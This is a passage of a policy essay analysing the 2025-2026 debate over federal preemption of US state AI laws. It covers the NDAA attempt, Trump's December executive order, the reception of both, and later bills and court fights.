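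Other counts support the same conclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI. Of those with a direct effect, governors had signed eleven, and nine more awaited a decision. These laws cover much more than frontier development, including chatbots and health care. Bills on frontier and foundation models made up 2.9% of the total, or six or seven bills. At Adler's rate of passage, only about one of them would become law. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* reviewed all of the more than 1,000 bills and found that the largest group, 223, dealt with AI in the public sector.

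The estimate of eight is still rough. The 80% failure rate is for state bills in general, and bills that large companies lobby against may fail more often. But laws accumulate, so eight a year would come to 80 over the ten years of the moratorium, and a company would have to follow all of them at once.

Mowshowitz conceded that eight laws a year could add up, and that "even one bill can be a big something". The second point matters more than the number of laws, because the supporters' best examples were single laws. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer cited an analysis forecasting that Colorado's AI Act would cost more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in the technology sector alone. If that is even half right, it hardly matters how many other bills only set up task forces. But the Colorado law had not yet taken effect, and the Institute for Law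 & AI wrote in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers or on companies using AI.

Adler also challenged critics to name actual contradictions between state laws instead of implying them by citing a large number of bills. Frazier and Thierer mostly describe duplication. States define terms like "developer" and "high-risk" differently, and if several states copied the annual inspections in the RAISE Act, a company might need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. A company can obey all of these laws, but doing so costs money. AEI compares this to privacy law, where nineteen states have their own laws. An executive at a large technology company told AEI's author that the company could be legally defensible but perhaps never technically compliant. That is one anecdote, but it describes a cost that counting bills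 would miss.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that such costs fall hardest on startups. Mowshowitz has a good reply when a law applies only to the largest developers. The head of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that rules based on a model's size or computing power favor large companies. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz called this a "zombie lie" because such rules exempt the newcomers they supposedly hurt. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that an industry group made a similar claim, calling the act an eviction notice for New York's AI startups, although the bill's authors said it covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. But the reply does not apply to Colorado's law, which covers systems based on the decisions they help make, however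 small the company that built them.

Both sides could learn more from what developers spend on compliance than from further counts of state laws. Several of these laws, including SB 53, are now in force, and developers know the staff hours and legal fees they have spent on them. If those costs are small and stay small as more states pass similar laws, the patchwork argument against such laws is much weaker. But if each new state adds a separate audit or filing, supporters of preemption were right to worry about even a handful of laws.

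### One state's law and the rest of the country

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's July post suggested that, because of the internet, any significant AI regulation is in effect national even if only one state passes it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes a similar complaint that California's market is large enough for its rules to become national standards, which people in other states have to live with even though they can't vote out the legislators responsible.

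Another commenter replied with Mowshowitz's own argument that Congress shouldn't stop the states from legislating if it could pass a law itself but won't. This doesn't answer the complaint, because Congress's ability to take over from California is not a reason for Californians to set the rules until then. Mowshowitz has no full answer either. He thinks rules for frontier models should be largely federal, so he can defend California's law as better than nothing, but not by arguing that California is the right place to write it.

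How much this matters depends on how often one state's rules spread. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from past cases that Congress has good reason to override a single state when its rule is unusual, seriously flawed, and likely to become the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food met all three conditions. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering labeling measures of their own. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, Colorado's AI Act arguably met the first two conditions but not the third. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had passed a much lighter one.

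Supporters of preemption often describe the problem as Democratic states imposing their views on everyone else. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 136 of 219 AI bills signed into law, or 62%, came from states that Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only 12th. These figures weaken the claim that the problem is partisan, but in them a law creating a task force counts the same as a law binding every major developer. California's few laws on frontier models probably matter more than dozens of others.

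The best evidence of whether one state's law sets policy for the country would be what companies do after it takes effect. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz cited a new Illinois ban on therapy chatbots as proof that states would still do stupid things. Companies could switch off their therapy chatbots only in Illinois, which would confine the damage to that state, or they could withdraw or redesign them everywhere, in which case Illinois would have decided for the whole country. A law like SB 53 will always have some national effect, because people in any state can read a published safety plan, but that effect places very little burden on people outside California.

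### Laws that preemption would miss

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, joked in 2025 about a future "Professional Fiduciary Integrity and Preservation Act of 2028", which would protect the public from legal and accounting services becoming too cheap. Mowshowitz thought such a law was quite possible but said the moratorium would not have stopped it. States already restrict certain kinds of work to licensed people, which shuts out AI along with everyone else who has no license.

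The House text mostly supports him. According to the R Street FAQ, states could still enforce requirements that applied in the same way to AI and to non-AI systems performing comparable functions, and a licensing law need not mention AI. But a human accountant is not obviously a "system", and the FAQ warned that the words "comparable functions" could lead to litigation. The Illinois ban is a clearer case because it singles out AI. The moratorium would probably have blocked it, but Illinois could then have tried to get the same result by defining therapy as something only a licensed human may provide.

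Mowshowitz wanted to close a similar gap, over licensing, in the White House outline. The outline would protect the use of AI only for activities that would be lawful without it, and practicing medicine without a license is unlawful with or without AI. Under the wording he wanted, a missing license might be a problem for the human but would never make it illegal to use the AI.

Although this shows that two particular proposals would have missed a harmful kind of law, preemption could still do some good. The moratorium would have blocked Colorado's AI Act, which Mowshowitz dislikes, and a better-drafted bill could also cover licensing.

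Nobody can say with confidence which laws preemption would leave in place. Supporters rely on generally applicable laws to protect people, but the Institute for Law & AI found very little agreement among experts on what that phrase means for AI. SB 53 would almost certainly not qualify, since it puts new duties on AI companies specifically. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It bans copying a musician's voice without permission by any technological means, so it doesn't single out AI, but legislators obviously passed it because AI had made such copying easy. It is also unclear what would happen to an old law that wasn't written with AI in mind but burdens AI more than other technologies. The institute found no court decisions that helped much with these questions, and it expected courts to disagree on the answers.

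The White House outline left this unclear. It asked Congress not to preempt generally applicable laws protecting children. An article in Lawfare observed that, on one reading, this would leave child-safety laws written specifically for AI open to preemption. The outline would also preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* says this phrase has no established meaning in federal preemption law.

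In his review of the outline, Mowshowitz wrote that if states may enforce only their general laws, companies will still face a patchwork, because those laws differ from state to state just as AI laws do. He thought this could even increase the overall burden, but he gave no figures comparing its costs with those of a patchwork of AI laws. Congress could remove much of the legal uncertainty without waiting for the courts by naming in the bill the state laws it meant to override, starting with SB 53, Colorado's AI Act and the ELVIS Act.

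## The defense bill attempt and the December executive order

Preemption returned to Congress in November 2025, four months after the Senate had voted it down. By then California had enacted SB 53, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

The industry had also started spending on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and several senior people at OpenAI had created Leading the Future, a political fund known as a super PAC, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #143* that the fund was copying the crypto industry, which had attacked unfriendly candidates with many ads about unrelated issues. He thought the attack might help Bores, because voters who had never heard of the RAISE Act would learn that AI companies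 hated its author. A week later, in *AI #144*, he reported that Brad Carson was raising $50 million for a rival network.

### The defense bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. On Monday 17 November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the House was "looking at" adding preemption (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Yearend Fight Over Moratorium*). On Tuesday, President Trump called for one federal standard that would protect children and prevent censorship. He had reportedly just met the director of Build American AI, a lobbying group linked to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round*.

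Mowshowitz replied that everyone wanted a federal framework and asked what was in it. Scalise did not publish one. MacKenzie wrote in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber's version of the NDAA had contained preemption, and that nobody had released even a summary of the new provision's scope or length. LawAI guessed from the last-minute timing that the provision might resemble the summer's moratorium.

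Opposition again came from both parties, but this time Democrats had more power to block the measure because the NDAA, unlike the budget bill, would need 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said his party would keep the moratorium out. He pointed to Anthropic's announcement days earlier that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets.

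Among Republicans, Governors Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senators Mike Rounds and Josh Hawley objected. DeSantis called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. Mowshowitz said of him, much as he had of Blackburn in July, that he was not focusing on the most important concerns but that his instincts were "not wrong". The Washington Stand quoted Hawley arguing that most of the states in question were Republican ones trying to protect families from child pornographers and traffickers.

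Voters seemed to oppose it too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* cited a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 57% opposed putting preemption in the NDAA. This is modest evidence, since it is one poll with a sponsor that cares about the result, and most people had probably never considered the question. But it fits what Mowshowitz had been reporting for months, that Americans dislike AI and want more control over it.

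On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the NDAA wasn't the "best place" for preemption and said Republican leaders were looking for another place to put it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this second defeat might hurt the industry more than the first.

Mowshowitz covered the defeat in *AI #145* under the heading "My Offer Is Nothing". He predicted that supporters would try again on every must-pass bill until the 2026 elections, offering little or nothing in exchange each time. He acknowledged that this was only an opening offer, and that Scalise and Cruz might have discussed some protection for children, exceptions for intellectual property, or even a version of SB 53, "up to a point". But he thought they actually wanted a ban with no federal rules attached. Outsiders could not check this because Scalise and Cruz never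 published a text, though publishing one could easily have proved him wrong.

He also noticed that the stock market had barely reacted. He reasoned that either investors had already expected the defeat, or preemption didn't matter to the value of AI companies, in which case the country didn't need it. This argument is weaker than he suggests, because a White House draft order had been public for two weeks by then and investors could reasonably have expected the fight to continue. Share prices are also a poor measure of the effect on startups, which supporters say suffer most from the patchwork of state laws, because most startups are not publicly traded.

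### The draft order

Transformer had published that draft on 19 November, while Scalise was still trying to use the defense bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* that the draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The White House then apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

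An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot override state law by itself, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explains that the order therefore relies on suing the states, threatening their funding, and asking federal agencies to find grounds for preemption in laws Congress has already passed.

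The first lever is an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. One of its arguments would be that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws for burdening trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Mowshowitz thought it was nonsense to claim that all state AI laws should be struck down on this ground. But he called the lawsuits "fair play" and said it would be good to have clear answers from the courts.

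The Commerce Department would review state laws and list the "onerous" ones as targets. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Mowshowitz wished the lawyers "good luck" and found it absurd that publishing safety protocols could raise a serious free-speech problem.

He was probably too dismissive about this. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked, on First Amendment grounds, part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. SB 53 is easier to defend because a description of how a company tests for catastrophic risks is more technical and less political than an account of what it considers hate speech. But a company challenging SB 53 could still have cited the 2024 ruling as precedent.

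The funding threat worried Mowshowitz more. Under the draft, a state with a law on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to its non-deployment BEAD money, the broadband funds not spent on building networks. The draft's rationale was that such laws threaten connectivity and so undermine the program. Mowshowitz objected that if the government believes a law is unconstitutional, it should challenge the law in court rather than withhold money Congress has already allocated. His objection was stronger because the Senate had rejected almost the same condition in July, and the White House was now trying to impose it without Congress.

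The draft also assigned tasks to two independent agencies. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), would consult with David Sacks and start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws. Mowshowitz called this step "actually helpful", but didn't think anyone who wanted a meaningful disclosure rule would ask the FCC for it. He suspected the administration was looking for the weakest rule that would let it say it had preempted the states. He also remarked that preemption requires a law, which isn't quite right, because an agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. But the FCC regulates communications, and Congress has never clearly given it authority over AI models.

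The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The theory was that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers, and so conflicts with the federal ban. Mowshowitz called this theory "wild". Even if courts accepted it, the theory would be of little use against SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety plans and doesn't require a model to change its answers.

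Yet the draft specifically criticized SB 53, calling it burdensome and dismissing its concern with catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". It also blamed state laws on supporters of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that Sacks had also said SB 53 would be acceptable as a federal standard, and was angry that an official document repeated what he considered Sacks's lie about Anthropic.

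### Bargaining tactic or declaration of war

*AI #143* quotes a charitable interpretation from Anton Leicht, who wanted a deal on preemption. Opponents of preemption had no reason to negotiate as long as they could pass more state laws and wait for a friendlier Congress. An order that put those laws in doubt, even on weak legal grounds, would give them a reason to settle. But Leicht thought this would work only if the administration also offered something, such as transparency and child-safety rules in the NDAA, and he saw almost no public sign of an offer.

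Mowshowitz called the draft a "declaration of war". He predicted that it would fail in court and make it harder to reach a good deal, because its hostile language and lack of concessions would entrench opponents and provoke a backlash. In *AI #144*, he told the industry that its future opponents would be worse than those Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had been fighting, whom he described as a fundamentally libertarian group that wanted the lightest rules that would address extinction risk. The new opponents would include people who wanted to take "a wrecking ball" to AI, and Steve Bannon was already preparing to turn the Trump base against it.

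In July, Mowshowitz had mostly advised his own side, telling people who fear extinction to keep talking about it. In November he was also trying to persuade the industry to want a deal while it could still make one with people like him. In the same post he said he had read Dean Ball's draft bill in full and called it serious, though he had concerns about several parts. He knew of no other concrete proposal for preemption.

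By *AI #146*, published on the day of the signing, Mowshowitz had given up on the White House making an offer. Sacks had announced the order and tried to reassure critics about the "4 Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. Mowshowitz noticed that frontier safety wasn't on the list, and described the promised federal rulebook as "a blank sheet of paper". He expected the order to have no real effect on state laws. His legal sources considered the constitutional challenges extremely weak, similar orders about climate policy seemed to have done nothing, and courts would probably rule the funding threat illegal. He thought the administration hated to lose and wanted to save face after two defeats in Congress.

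### The signed version

Trump signed the order on 11 December with Cruz and Sacks beside him. He said AI developers needed "a central source of approval", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. California's SB 53 does not require developers to get approval for anything, so Trump was describing heavier regulation than California had adopted.

The new title was "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In *AI #147*, Mowshowitz went through the other changes. The order no longer attacked SB 53, named only Colorado's AI Act, and had clearer legal language for reviewing state laws. It also said the administration's future proposal to Congress should leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure, and how states buy and use AI. He accepted that these were improvements.

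Supporters and critics disagreed about how much the exemptions mattered. Neil Chilson, who had supported the summer's moratorium, wrote that they countered the "non-stop rhetoric" about a total federal takeover. He argued that only Congress can preempt an otherwise legal child-safety law, so the order could threaten such laws only through its proposal to Congress, which now exempted them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had analyzed the draft in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), replied that critics weren't worried about the legislative proposal, which is only advice that Congress can ignore. The sections on lawsuits and federal grants have immediate effects, and neither exempts child-safety laws.

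Chilson was right about the formal meaning of preemption, but Bullock had the better argument about the order. If the Commerce Department listed a child-safety law, the state could lose federal money by enforcing it, whatever the administration later recommended to Congress. The order left that choice to the administration, which might well have decided not to list such laws because attacking them would have been very unpopular. Mowshowitz added that some defenders of the order called it preemption when they praised it but denied that it was when critics complained.

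The order's supporters disagreed about who had won. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told Bannon that the softer text was a victory over the "tech bros", who had wanted total amnesty for AI. Sacks welcomed the praise. Mowshowitz compared Davis to someone celebrating because a thief took only some of his lunch money, and sided with the *Wall Street Journal*'s Tim Higgins, who portrayed the order as a win for big technology companies.

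But Mowshowitz wrote that big technology companies didn't want this win, and that he had seen no sign of Google or OpenAI supporting the order. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his coverage. He had reported that Google and other large companies backed the moratorium in June, and that senior people at OpenAI had helped create Leading the Future. The companies may have disliked this order because its doubtful legality gave them little certainty, but several had worked for the same result.

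Mowshowitz credited Andreessen Horowitz with publishing an actual federal framework that week. It would have barred states from regulating AI, except by enforcing existing law and deciding some local questions. In return, it would have required parental consent for users under 13, federal measurement of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, and disclosure of details such as a model's release date and languages. It also included public funding for research, training and computing infrastructure. Mowshowitz summarized the offer as "nothing, except also give us money". That is fair on frontier safety, because the government would have measured dangerous capabilities without requiring developers to do anything about them, but unfair to the child-safety rules, which would have been new federal requirements.

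Chilson also challenged people who had called the July moratorium federal overreach to condemn a newer proposal, apparently Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data center construction. Mowshowitz had already written that stopping construction, especially in America alone, would be "deeply foolish", so his opposition to preemption did not depend on siding with anyone who wanted to slow the industry.

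### The predictions in 2026

Mowshowitz's final prediction was that the order would mostly "quietly do nothing". State legislatures mostly acted as if he was right. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, SB 53 took effect in January, and legislators introduced hundreds more AI bills in early 2026.

Colorado was the exception. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, describes a court fight over the state's AI law and treats it as the test case. The law was the only one the signed order named, and Mowshowitz had written in *AI #147* that it was "plausibly unconstitutional in various ways". A ruling against the law would fit his expectation that the administration might win somewhere, but would not necessarily endanger SB 53, which imposes very different duties.

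The effect of the funding threat is harder to judge, because a bill that legislators drop for fear of losing federal money looks like any other failed bill. The administration could also press states without the order, as it did when it told legislators in Republican Utah that HB 286 was unfixable. In his December posts, Mowshowitz concentrated on what courts would allow and said little about this kind of party pressure, which needs no legal authority.

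His prediction that supporters would keep trying was essentially correct. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested a series of federal preemption moves since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He also predicted well what the White House would offer, since its March outline for Congress had no rules for frontier development.

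On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which Mowshowitz had not expected. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The three-year limit and the audits come close to the terms Mowshowitz set in November, but whether the draft meets them depends on what the government could do after a bad audit.

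The draft also counts against his claim that the executive order would poison the well, since a Democrat backed three years of preemption six months after it. But other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of that hostility may have come from a year of empty offers, but unions and consumer groups had their own reasons to dislike a freeze on state law.

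Meanwhile, the executive branch was developing oversight of frontier models. According to Chen, in *Trump Pulled the Federal AI Review Order at the Last Minute*, Trump pulled an order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, that would have had the government examine frontier models before release. An order on testing frontier models followed in June.

As of October 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Democrats then did well in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to remain after the election but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.
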